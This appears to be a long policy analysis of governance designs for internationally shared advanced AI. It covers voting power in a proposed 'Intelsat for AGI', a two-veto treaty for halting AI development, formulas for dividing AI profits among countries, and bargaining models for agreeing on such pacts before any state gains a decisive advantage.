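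The early European Economic Community shows how far a country's power can differ from its share of the votes. In 1958, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Community's executive, the Commission, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Of the 42 swings across the 14 winning combinations, each large country had 10 (24%), Belgium and the Netherlands had six each (14%), and Luxembourg had none. Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome only if the countries voting with it had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number. It therefore had 6% of the votes but no power over these proposals, though it had some power elsewhere because certain decisions required unanimity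 and others required the support of at least four countries.

The same method works for Intelsat for AGI. For simplicity, suppose that all the equity carries votes and that the members form four blocs: the United States, the eight other founders, the countries that buy shares later, and the countries in good standing.

| Bloc | Votes | Power over ordinary decisions | Power over major decisions, two thirds of votes only | Power over major decisions, with the founders' test |
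|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Other founders | 15% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Countries in good standing would be in Luxembourg's position. With the United States they would have 62% of the vote, which is too little to win, and any winning coalition that also included the founders or the buyers would still win without them. Their reserved equity would give them income, but more than a hundred countries could vote together and never change a result.

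The founders' test would help the eight smaller founders at the expense of everyone who joined later. If China bought the whole 23%, it would have more votes than those eight combined. But as long as the eight stayed united, they and the United States could pass any major decision without China, which would need the support of both the eight and the United States to pass one. China's votes would matter if the founders split. If five of the eight sided with the United States, they would pass the founders' test but have only about 61% of the votes, so they would need support from later members.

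The index treats every combination as equally likely, although Britain will side with the United States more often than China will. It also ignores who drafts the proposals and who runs the data centres. Still, governments usually know who would win a vote, and this affects what they propose. Blake and Payton note that members of the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides most things by consensus, have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the support to win a formal vote.

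Penrose also worked out how to give people in large and small countries equal influence. Under certain assumptions, each country's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population. The United States has about 65 times as many people as New Zealand, so it would get about eight times as many votes, and roughly a quarter of the total among the nine founders. One assumption is that people within a country form their opinions independently, which is unrealistic when they share the same news and political parties. The United States would also have little reason to accept a quarter of the votes in a project that it could probably lead alone.

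### Two vetoes over a halt

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would put an Executive Council in charge, and the United States and China would have to agree on all of its "proactive" decisions. Other countries could attend some of the Council's meetings and join the debate, but they couldn't vote. By the Banzhaf index, the United States and China would each have 50% of the power and everyone else would have none.

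The Council would appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, to run a technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the safety rules. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

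A double veto suits a halt better than a joint project. If the two governments disagree about whether to allow a larger training run, the ban stays in place, which is the purpose of the treaty. But the ban could weaken during the disagreement if banned research continued in secret, because better training methods would mean that runs at the legal limit produced more capable models. The Director-General could lower the limit to compensate, but after 30 days either government could restore the old one by withholding its approval.

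Each government could also use its veto to win concessions on unrelated issues. The technical body can permit larger runs for safe uses, such as medical software, but Council members can veto that permission. During a tariff dispute with China, the United States could hold up a Chinese cancer-screening model that everyone considered harmless.

The rules for inspections have a more serious gap. The Council approves "challenge inspections", which look into suspected violations, but the article that sets up the Council doesn't define which Council decisions are proactive. If approving an inspection is one of them, China could block an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could block one of an American data centre. The drafters could fix this by not letting a government vote on inspections of its own territory. But with only two members on the Council, each could then send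 inspectors into the other's most secret laboratories whenever it liked.

The treaty allows the Council to expand, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many countries have to agree to a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Admitting France would give Europe a voice but also add a third veto. One compromise would let France and others vote on the budget and on exceptions for safe uses, while only the United States and China could veto changes to the limits.

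### Which decisions need the strictest rule

Forethought found that existing organisations tend to keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and amendments. NATO requires unanimity, and so does the Council of the EU on tax and security. An AI treaty would also have to apply its strictest rules to decisions about the AI itself.

The draft for Intelsat for AGI requires two thirds of the votes for nine kinds of major decision. Members would choose the company or companies that build AGI, set limits on the AI's instructions, and decide when to deploy a model or release its weights. They would also decide whether to pass intellectual property to companies, exclude applicants, recognise countries as in good standing, amend the treaty and enforce it. Using the same threshold for all nine is hard to justify, because some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. If members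 choose the wrong company, they can hire another, but they can't recall a model's weights after releasing them.

Releasing model weights is the decision best suited to unanimity, or to a near-unanimous threshold such as eight of the nine founders. The usual objection to unanimity is the risk of deadlock, but deadlock would do fairly little harm here. If Canada blocked a release, people could still use the model through the project's servers. They could not run and modify it themselves, which matters a good deal for self-determination, but the members could vote again the following year.

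Deployment is different because a deadlock could keep a useful medical model from patients for months. A two-thirds vote seems a reasonable requirement for starting a deployment, but it would be dangerous to require one for stopping a model that had begun helping people make biological weapons. A treaty could let any three founders suspend a model for 30 days, after which the full membership would have to vote to continue the suspension. To discourage founders from using suspensions as blackmail, it could let each founder join only one suspension per model unless new evidence appeared.

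A treaty would also need to define deployment, which the draft doesn't do. Before the public sees a new model, the project's researchers could use it to design the next one, and the host country's army could use it to plan operations. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely through internal use. If "deployment" means only public release, members would have no vote on the uses most likely to change the balance of power.

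The values and loyalties that developers build into the AI may matter more than any later vote. Developers increasingly set these out in a document called a constitution or model spec, and train the AI to follow it. Under Forethought's draft, setting limits on this document would take two thirds of the votes, and the limits should keep the AI from "being loyal to any single country or any single person". But the remaining details seem to be ordinary decisions, so the United States could write them alone. They might include what the AI does when two member governments give it conflicting orders.

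Even if the AI were loyal to the project as a whole and obeyed its every valid decision, it would obey the United States on all ordinary matters, since the United States could make those decisions alone. The AI would also have to refuse orders that needed a larger majority and hadn't received one. For example, if an American official told it to copy its weights to a military server, it should check that the members had approved the release. The treaty could state this rule, along with the ban on loyalty to one country or person, so that members couldn't change either without an amendment. The company's engineers might still have trained the model to do something else, so the other founders would need their own experts to test it.

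Amending the treaty must require at least as large a share of the votes as the strictest rule an amendment could change. If releasing weights required unanimity but amending the treaty took only two thirds, members holding two thirds of the votes could abolish the unanimity requirement and then release the weights. The power to decide which matters are major needs similar protection. On Intelsat's later board of governors, it took two thirds of the votes to overrule the chairman on whether a question was procedural or substantive. The AI draft has no equivalent rule. If a simple majority could decide whether a matter was major, the United States could declare any decision ordinary and then win the vote on it.

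Even a strict amendment rule can't stop powerful members from leaving and forming a new organization. In the 1990s, some members of the GATT, the main agreement on world trade, objected to new commitments that the largest economies wanted. Those economies left the GATT and founded the World Trade Organization. Other countries had to join the new organization and accept the commitments if they wanted to keep their trading rights with the large economies. The United States could do the same to its partners in an AI project if it could take the models and data centres with it.

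## What gains would be shared, and by what formula?

Countries in good standing would have almost no say in Intelsat for AGI, so their main reason to follow its rules would be the benefits they received in return. Dennis and colleagues describe three forms of benefit: the resources that developers use to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds a fourth, security. These forms differ in who gains, how easily the giver can withdraw them, and what harm a recipient could do with them.

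### Chips, skills and data

Development resources include chips, computing time, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. They go first to a country's own AI developers, and everyone else gains later if those developers build something useful. A Kenyan company with its own computing power might make a crop-disease tool for farmers who speak Luo, a market too small to interest a company in California.

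Computing power is the most flexible of these resources, because the same chips can train a model, adapt it or run it. The leader can withdraw access to cloud computing at any time but can't retrieve chips it has shipped. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could also pool their chips, as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. If several African governments owned such a pool, Kenya would depend on its neighbours instead of the United States.

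Skills can't be revoked once people have learned them, but those people can emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A treaty that paid for doctorates but not for laboratories would mostly train staff for companies abroad.

Sharing only one of these resources may achieve little. A data centre is of limited use without engineers, and neither helps people who are offline. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Cables and power lines are therefore a sensible, low-risk place to start. Detailed training methods and large amounts of compute are much riskier, because a recipient could use them to build a dangerous model or join the race to AGI.

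### Access to AI systems

Access can help people who will never train a model, such as a nurse who wants a second opinion on a scan. Price is one barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. The World Bank then classed a country as low-income if its average annual income was $1,145 or less, so a subscription cost at least 21% of the average income in those countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could pay subsidies instead, as donors already do for vaccines.

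The leader can choose how much access to give. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the leader could share a specialised model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could also filter the model's answers, monitor how people use it, limit its speed or the number of copies running at once, and keep the power to switch it off. For example, Kenya's hospitals might get the newest medical model under close monitoring, its universities might get a general model one generation behind the best, and anyone might be allowed to download the weights of a model three generations behind.

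A treaty would have to define how far the shared model could lag behind the leader's best. A fixed lag of one year would mean a much wider gap in capability if research sped up. A lag of one generation would adjust to the pace of research, but the leader would decide what counted as a generation and could keep its best systems unnamed and in-house. Setting the lag by scores on agreed tests would be safer for recipients, provided independent testers could also examine the leader's internal models.

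The number of copies a country can run matters as well, since a million copies of last year's model may benefit it more than a thousand copies of this year's. A promise of "access" could therefore be worth very little if it doesn't specify a quantity.

Access through the provider's servers is the easiest benefit to revoke, which leaves recipients open to pressure. A treaty could reduce the pressure by requiring notice before any cut-off, except for listed reasons such as an attempt to design a weapon.

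### Money

Recipients can spend money on AI or on something they need more, such as clean water. Who gains depends on whom the treaty pays. Yearly payments are easy to stop, while shares are harder to take back because the recipient owns them. Money doesn't spread dangerous abilities directly, but a government could use it to buy chips if anyone would sell them.

The money could come from company profits, taxes or ownership. Taxes need no new institution, since a government could collect more from AI companies and raise its foreign aid. But in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, so a promise of higher aid would not reassure recipients much.

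Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends. Dennis and colleagues point out that such a fund would act as insurance, because its value would probably rise as AI disrupted the economy. If AI replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, the fund would have more money to compensate them. But the insurance would fail if competition kept AI cheap. The workers would still lose their jobs, but most of the gain would go to the businesses that used AI, and the AI companies might have little profit to pay out.

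### Security guarantees and defensive technology

A state that fears domination will care more about its safety than about money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer other states military protection, early-warning systems, and defences against missiles, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could also verifiably commit to not building AI with certain offensive abilities, or to building AI that refuses orders to threaten other states.

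An installed defence system keeps working for as long as its owner can maintain it, even if a protector breaks a promise of military help when a war comes. But few defences are purely defensive. A missile shield protects a city and also lets its owner attack with less fear of retaliation. An AI model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help engineers repair them or help hackers exploit them.

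The leading state could share what its AI produces instead of the AI itself. For example, it could distribute a vaccine but keep the model that designed it, or find flaws in a power company's software and send the repairs. This would work well for vaccines but less well for software, because the leading state might have to read the recipient's code first. China's military, for example, would almost certainly not allow that for a missile system.

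### Would markets spread AI anyway?

A treaty to share AI may be redundant if people everywhere can soon buy good AI cheaply, an objection that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. They report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. In January 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month. This was about 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly. A tenfold drop would bring these shares to about 1% and 2%.

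The objection is strong for ordinary products. If a shopkeeper in Mumbai would have bought a subscription anyway, subsidising it only saves the shopkeeper money. The objection is much weaker for the most advanced systems, which the US government kept from foreign customers for a time in June 2026. Buying access to AI also doesn't give customers a share of its profits.

A treaty should therefore concentrate on what markets are unlikely to provide, such as guaranteed access to restricted models and a share of profits. It also needs a fair baseline for measuring gains. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them as a "benefit". Recipients would then make concessions to get back what they had. Drafters could prevent this by recording what each country could buy on the day talks began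 and counting only additions to that as gains.

### Would sharing spread danger?

Wider access to powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it, perhaps to make a biological weapon. It can also create more competitors, who may skip safety tests to keep up. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that these harms could outweigh the benefits. Suppose sharing a model's weights brought poor countries $10 billion a year, but added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a pandemic that cost $20 trillion. The expected loss would be $20 billion a year, twice the gain.

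This objection and the previous one apply to different models. Sharing a model that anyone can already download adds little benefit or risk, while sharing a restricted model adds more of both, so the level of access matters most for restricted models. A tool that reads X-rays is useful to a clinic and nearly useless to a terrorist. A general model that can plan laboratory work is far more dangerous, and a filter may not be enough, since researchers find ways around filters.

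Cloud providers could check that customers weren't using shared computing power to train high-risk models. Until controls built into the chips are reliable too, it seems reasonable to share access, products and money widely, but model weights and large numbers of chips only with states the leader would trust not to misuse them.

### Five ways to divide the money

A treaty that sets aside money needs a rule for dividing it. The simplest rule is to pay members in proportion to their investment. Under Forethought's plan, a yearly profit of $1 trillion would bring the United States $520 billion for its 52% share, or about $1,500 per American. This rule helps a project raise capital, but it gives nothing to countries that can't afford to invest.

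Paying every state the same amount fits the idea that states are legally equal, and both poor and rich governments can understand it. Dividing the gains by population would instead treat people as equal. Which is fairer depends on whether the gains belong to governments or to people, but equal payments per state would give someone in Tonga thousands of times the claim of someone in India, which is hard to justify.

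Payments based on need do the most good per dollar. If a $100 billion fund went entirely to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $143 a year, or 39 cents a day, which would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by about a fifth. Divided among 7.5 billion people, the same fund would give each about $13 a year. But payments based on need would offer little or nothing to middle-income countries without much extreme poverty, whose cooperation the treaty might need. They would also shrink as a country grew richer, which gives its government a small reason to understate its progress.

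The remaining possibility is to pay by bargaining strength, which is what happens if negotiators adopt no principle. In the simplest version of John Nash's theory of bargaining, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, and they split the extra equally. Suppose a joint project would earn $1,000 billion a year. The United States would earn $900 billion without Dutch chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands would earn $10 billion by selling the machines elsewhere. The deal adds $90 billion, so the United States gets $945 billion and the Netherlands gets $55 billion. If the United States first stockpiled enough chips to earn $980 billion alone, the deal would add only $10 billion, and the Dutch share would fall to $15 billion.

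If the treaty divided gains by bargaining strength, Kenya would receive nothing, because it adds nothing to the AI project and can withhold nothing from it. A government that could sabotage data centres would do better, since the others would pay it not to. The rule would therefore give states a reason to become more dangerous before the talks. Some payment for strength is probably unavoidable, because strong states won't sign without it, but the treaty can set aside a separate fund for everyone else.

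### The reserve in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing. It divides half of this reserve equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project pays out $1 trillion in profit in a year, and about 180 states with a combined 7.5 billion people qualify, roughly the whole world outside the nine founders. Each half of the reserve would then receive $50 billion. Every state would get about $278 million from the equal half and about $6.67 per inhabitant from the population half.

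| Country | Equal half | Population half | Total | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state of 100,000 people | $278 million | $0.7 million | $278 million | $2,780 |
| Kenya (57 million) | $278 million | $380 million | $658 million | $11.50 |
| India (1.47 billion) | $278 million | $9.8 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.90 |

The half divided equally among states would be worth about $2,780 to each person in the smallest of these states and 19 cents to each Indian. In Tonga, which has roughly 100,000 people, $278 million would be about half of a year's economic output. Kenya's total payment would be about 0.5% of its annual output. Unless profits were many times larger, the reserve would transform a few dozen tiny countries but make little difference to most people in the world.

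The practical argument for the equal half is that the project needs a promise from each government, and a government that would receive only $670,000 a year might not bother to send a delegation. But Tonga was never going to build a frontier model, and $278 million is far more than it would take to persuade it not to. Equal payments would also reward countries for dividing, because the people of a state that split in two would collect the payment twice.

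The draft also leaves unclear whether the nine founders could claim part of the reserve, since members receive all the benefits of countries in good standing plus some of their own. If they could, including their 760 million people would lower the population payment to about $6.05 a head.

The reserve is also a fixed percentage, so excluding one country increases what the others receive. If China lost its good standing, the population payment would rise to about $8.20, and India would gain roughly $2.3 billion a year. Governments that judged China's conduct, or gave evidence about it, would then have a financial interest in the result. A treaty could instead hold China's money in a separate account and release it when China complied again. The other countries would gain nothing from the exclusion, and China would have more reason to return as the money accumulated.

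### The Seabed Authority's search for a formula

The International Seabed Authority has tried to write a formula for sharing income from seabed mining before there is any to share. Its *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) identifies two reasons to share the income: common ownership of the seabed, which would give everyone an equal claim, and reducing inequality, which would give poor countries more. The Law of the Sea Convention supports both, because it declares mining to be for the benefit of humankind and gives special weight to the needs of developing states.

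An ownership claim is harder to make for AI, since companies built it with private money. But they trained it on text that people all over the world wrote, and Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that talk of "sharing" AI's benefits hides the extractive origins of the profits. The writers' contribution supports some payment in proportion to population, though it doesn't show how much of the profit comes from the text rather than from the chips and engineers.

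The Authority's finance committee developed three formulas. Each multiplies a country's share of world population by a weight that is larger for poorer countries. Economists commonly calculate such a weight by dividing the average income of all countries by the country's own and raising the result to a power, η (eta). For example, two countries might have equal populations, but one has a quarter of the average income and the other has four times the average. If η is 0, income has no effect and each gets half. If η is 0.5, the weights are 2 and 0.5, so the poorer country gets 80%. If η is 1, the weights are 4 and 0.25, and it gets 94%.

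In the committee's tests, population affected the shares far more than income did, and a few countries received exceptionally large shares under every formula, mostly because populations vary so much. India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, while average incomes differ by a factor of a few hundred at most. The committee was surprised to find that a higher η made the distribution less equal. This is probably because it gave still more to large, poor countries that already had the largest totals. Inequality measured between states would then rise, even if the money was reaching poorer people.

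One way to limit the extremes is to set a floor and a ceiling on each state's share. The committee considered the limits in the Authority's scale of membership fees, 0.01% and 16.31%. If Intelsat for AGI divided its whole $100 billion reserve by population within these limits, the state of 100,000 people would get $10 million, or $100 per person, and India would get $16.3 billion, or about $11 per person. This would still give a small state a good reason to take part, at less than a twentieth of the cost of Forethought's version.

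The Authority must also cover its running costs before it distributes anything, and then pay into a fund that compensates developing countries for export income they lose when seabed mining lowers the price of their minerals. An AI treaty could copy this order and compensate countries that lose call-centre or software work before dividing the rest. It would have to separate losses caused by AI from losses caused by a recession or bad policy, which would be much harder for office work than for cobalt prices.

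Work on the formulas has since stalled. A UN report warned in 1971 that if the sums were small, paying every government would spread the money too thinly, and that programmes for the poorest countries might be a better use of it. The committee later explored a fund for research and other global public goods. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) shows that in July 2026 its members had not settled on a formula and were still discussing whether such a fund should distribute money directly or indirectly, and whether states should have to spend it on particular goals. In March 2026, the Authority's Council had again failed to approve any mining, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*.

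The delay has done little harm so far, because nobody has paid in any money. An analysis for Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, predicts that states would receive extremely small sums even with six mines running. AI profits could grow from small to enormous within a few years, so negotiators would have less time than the Seabed Authority has had.

### Vaccine set-asides

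The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, shares medical products instead of money. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they produced them. They would donate at least 10% of their production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*.

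In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that poorer countries have usually received little for such material.

A share of production is better than cash when the product is scarce. If every country wants vaccines in the same month, giving a poor country more money may only push up the price. The same could happen if AGI could do almost any job but there weren't enough chips to run it. If a project could run 100 million AI workers at once and donated a tenth of that capacity, divided by population among the same 7.5 billion people, Kenya would get about 76,000 AI workers, whatever anyone else was willing to pay.

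But the agreement isn't in force, because governments haven't finished the annex that sets out how the exchange would work. They can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts with manufacturers but differ over when a company's duty to share would begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate from.

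In November 2026 Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, two years after they agreed on the 20%. An AI treaty that announced a percentage and left the contracts for later could be delayed in the same way.

One difficulty is proving that a company used a particular country's sample. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that governments should instead enforce sharing when they authorise and buy the finished products, because they have reliable power over manufacturers at that point. The same approach would suit AI. Nigeria could hardly prove how much a model had learned from Nigerian websites, but the African Union's members could jointly refuse to let a company sell in their countries until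 it paid into the fund. The threat would work only if access to those customers were worth more to the company than the payment.

### The Windfall Clause and other claims on company profits

A sharing formula can also apply directly to companies. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company promises 20% of any profit above $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of world output. If its profit were $1 trillion, it would owe nothing. If its profit were $3 trillion, it would owe 20% of $1.8 trillion, or $360 billion.

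The high threshold makes the promise cheap at first. If the company thinks it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning $3 trillion, the expected cost is $3.6 billion, and it gets the good publicity immediately. But the company would be most tempted to break the promise when the money came due. Shareholders might also sue directors for giving profits away, which is why Dennis and colleagues suggest making the commitment legally binding from the start.

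OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. It capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. The company dropped the cap in October 2025, before returns had reached it, and its non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the shares instead. The shares may still bring the foundation a great deal of money, but the people around the world who might have benefited had no vote on the change. The Windfall Clause remains a proposal. According to Dennis and colleagues, no company in the AI supply chain other than OpenAI had a structure in January 2025 that required it to pay out profits above a threshold.

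The Convention on Biological Diversity starts collecting at much lower profits. It asks companies that use genetic sequence data to contribute to its Cali Fund, and its draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* reaffirms indicative rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion would owe $400 million at the profit rate or $100 million at the revenue rate. If it made a loss on the same revenue, it would owe nothing at the profit rate but still $100 million at the revenue rate.

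An AI treaty could usefully combine the approaches by charging a small levy on revenue now and a much higher rate on very large profits later. The levy would give recipients some income and test the payment system before much depended on it. Revenue is also harder to hide than profit, which a company can shrink by spending everything on new data centres or moving income to a subsidiary.

### Paying governments or people

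If a treaty divides money by population, its members still have to decide who receives the money in each country. Governments can pay for things that individuals can't buy alone, such as a power grid, and they have tax offices and banks to handle the money. But Dennis and colleagues note that payments through governments raise concerns about transparency and political interference. For example, India's government could spend its $10 billion on clinics, weapons or contracts for political allies.

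Money from abroad can also change how a government treats its people. A government that depends on taxes needs citizens who work and are willing to pay, which gives them some influence. Michael Ross and other political scientists have found that oil income tends to help autocrats stay in power, although Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this. AI could make the problem worse, because a government with foreign income and AI workers, police and soldiers would need little from its citizens. The danger is greatest in small states, whose share of the equally divided half of Forethought's reserve could exceed their entire tax revenue.

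*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could pay the citizens of other countries directly, as a sort of international basic income. This would give people some independence from their own government. A farmer with a guaranteed income can more easily refuse to sell a vote or work for an official. But the payer would gain influence. If a foreign project sent every Kenyan family money each month, a hint that payments might stop after an election could change how people voted. Outsiders would also be deciding how to spend money within a country, which even an honest government could reasonably resent.

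Small payments may not be worth sending. A $2 transfer fee would use up 30% of a yearly payment of $6.67 but only 0.2% of a payment of $1,000, so direct payments make more sense if profits become very large. They also require a register of everyone entitled to them, which the government would probably maintain. Officials could leave out a minority, invent recipients or tax the money back.

A treaty could pay governments at first and gradually shift to paying individuals as the sums grew. It could cap what each government receives, perhaps at 5% of its country's output, and send everything above that to the people. It could also keep paying individuals when their government broke the rules, so that families in a suspended country didn't lose their income because of a training run they knew nothing about.

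The rule for dividing the money would have to be in the treaty, not only in national law. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the next year.

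## When should the bargain be struck, and how long should it bind?

States can most easily agree on how to divide AI's gains while none of them knows which will have the most to give away. Once one country has a decisive strategic advantage, it can keep everything, and the others have nothing to offer it. Forethought compares this to insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can make a deal that suits them both only before lightning strikes the house. But governments that sign early have to decide before they know what AI will do, and they may regret it.

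### Why states might agree before anyone has won

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources. The units are arbitrary and could stand for anything that makes a state rich or powerful. Without a deal, one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both governments think each country is equally likely to win.

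On average, each side can expect about 5,000 units from this gamble, the same as from an equal split. The split is better only if the two sides dislike risk. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a state. Going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, so an even gamble between them is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Those 100 units are the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. At even odds, it is the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together, √(10,000 × 1) = 100. A treaty that gives each side 5,000 units therefore offers 50 times what each would settle for.

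If a state wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is 10,000 to the power p, and its rival's is 10,000 to the power 1 − p. The surplus is 10,000 minus the sum of these two amounts, and the two sides can divide it however they like.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
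| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is better for both sides than the gamble unless one of them is certain to win. But an equal split suits both only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. A state with a better chance than that values the gamble at more than the 5,000 units it would get from an equal split.

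Forethought also argues that waiting reduces the expected surplus, whatever the odds are today. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and in a year both sides will put it at either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be 9,353 if the odds are 70% or 6,016 if they are 90%, which averages 7,685.

A delay is less harmful than this suggests, because the two sides will still have all 10,000 units to divide next year. The surplus shrinks because what they could get without a deal improves on average. If they split the surplus equally today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait until next year, the United States gets either 5,308 or 6,989, and China gets the rest. Since both dislike risk, the United States values next year's deal at about 6,091 units and China values it at about 3,759. China could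 offer the United States 6,150 units today and both would be better off than if they waited, but their combined gain would be only about 150 units. The much greater danger of waiting is that one side wins before they sign a deal.

An early pact would also weaken the motive to race, since each side would get 5,000 units whoever won. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes Forethought's argument, replied that two governments willing to cooperate on superintelligence should instead agree not to build it until experts broadly agreed on how to do so safely. The governments could agree to both a halt and a resource pact. MIRI's proposed halt leaves open who would own the gains once it ended, and the pact could settle that in advance.

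Governments are also unsure how large the gains will be, so they could benefit from trading risk. In Forethought's example, two people will each have 100 units if the gains are large and 10 if they are small, with even odds. One of them doesn't mind risk and the other has logarithmic utility. The cautious one agrees to pay 30 units if the gains are large and to receive 8 if they are small. The bold one's average rises from 55 to 66, and the cautious one's certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount they would value as much as the gamble) rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Similarly, Kenya might prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a share of profits that could turn out to be tiny, and a richer member might be happy to provide that payment in exchange for the share.

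### Would real states see it this way?

The case for an equal split depends heavily on how much states dislike risk. If a state values every unit equally, a 50-50 gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the total, so the state gains nothing from a deal. If value rises with the square root of resources, which is a milder form of risk aversion, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units and an equal split is worth roughly twice as much.

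Strong risk aversion is plausible for wealth, because a country 500 times as rich as it is today would have few urgent uses for another doubling. Power is different because it is relative. A state with 5,000 units isn't dominant if its rival also has 5,000, so a leader who wants dominance might prefer to gamble. But falling to 1 unit could end a country's independence, and most governments would give up a great deal to avoid that.

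A bold state would also get better terms from a cautious one. Suppose the odds are even, the United States values every unit equally and China has logarithmic utility. The United States won't accept less than about 5,001 units, while China would accept as few as 100. If they split the rest equally, the United States gets about 7,450 and China gets 2,550. Each government therefore has a reason to seem more willing to gamble than it is.

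But racing may also destroy some of the prize. If there is a 10% chance that a race ends in a war or an AI disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, an even gamble is worth only about 4,500 units to a state that values every unit equally, so even a state with no risk aversion would do better with an equal split. This argument may be more persuasive to a president who doesn't see diminishing returns to national power.

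Forethought also assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, they can still reach a deal when both are very overconfident. If each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and an equal split still satisfies both. If each thinks it has a 95% chance, together they demand 12,620 units, which is more than there is to divide. A deal is much harder to reach if the governments value every unit equally, because they would demand too much even if each expected only a 60% chance of winning.

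Overconfidence on one side mainly affects the terms. If the United States is 99% sure of winning, it demands 9,120 units. A deal is still possible if China thinks the odds are even and will accept 100, but China can't get more than 880.

Comparing evidence could bring the two estimates closer, but each side has reasons to exaggerate its progress and hide its methods. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that similar incentives are one reason states fail to reach bargains that would avoid war.

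The case for a pact also depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the winner would get 6,000 units and the loser 4,000, the gamble would be worth 4,899 to each side. An equal split would add only about 100, which would hardly make a pact worth negotiating.

The uncertainty that makes a bargain attractive may also be dangerous. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far the technology has come and may misjudge one another. She suggests that faster development could make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development already leads developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. If Kreps is right about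 the danger, governments should sign a treaty soon. Building AGI faster would end the uncertainty but leave less time to make a deal.

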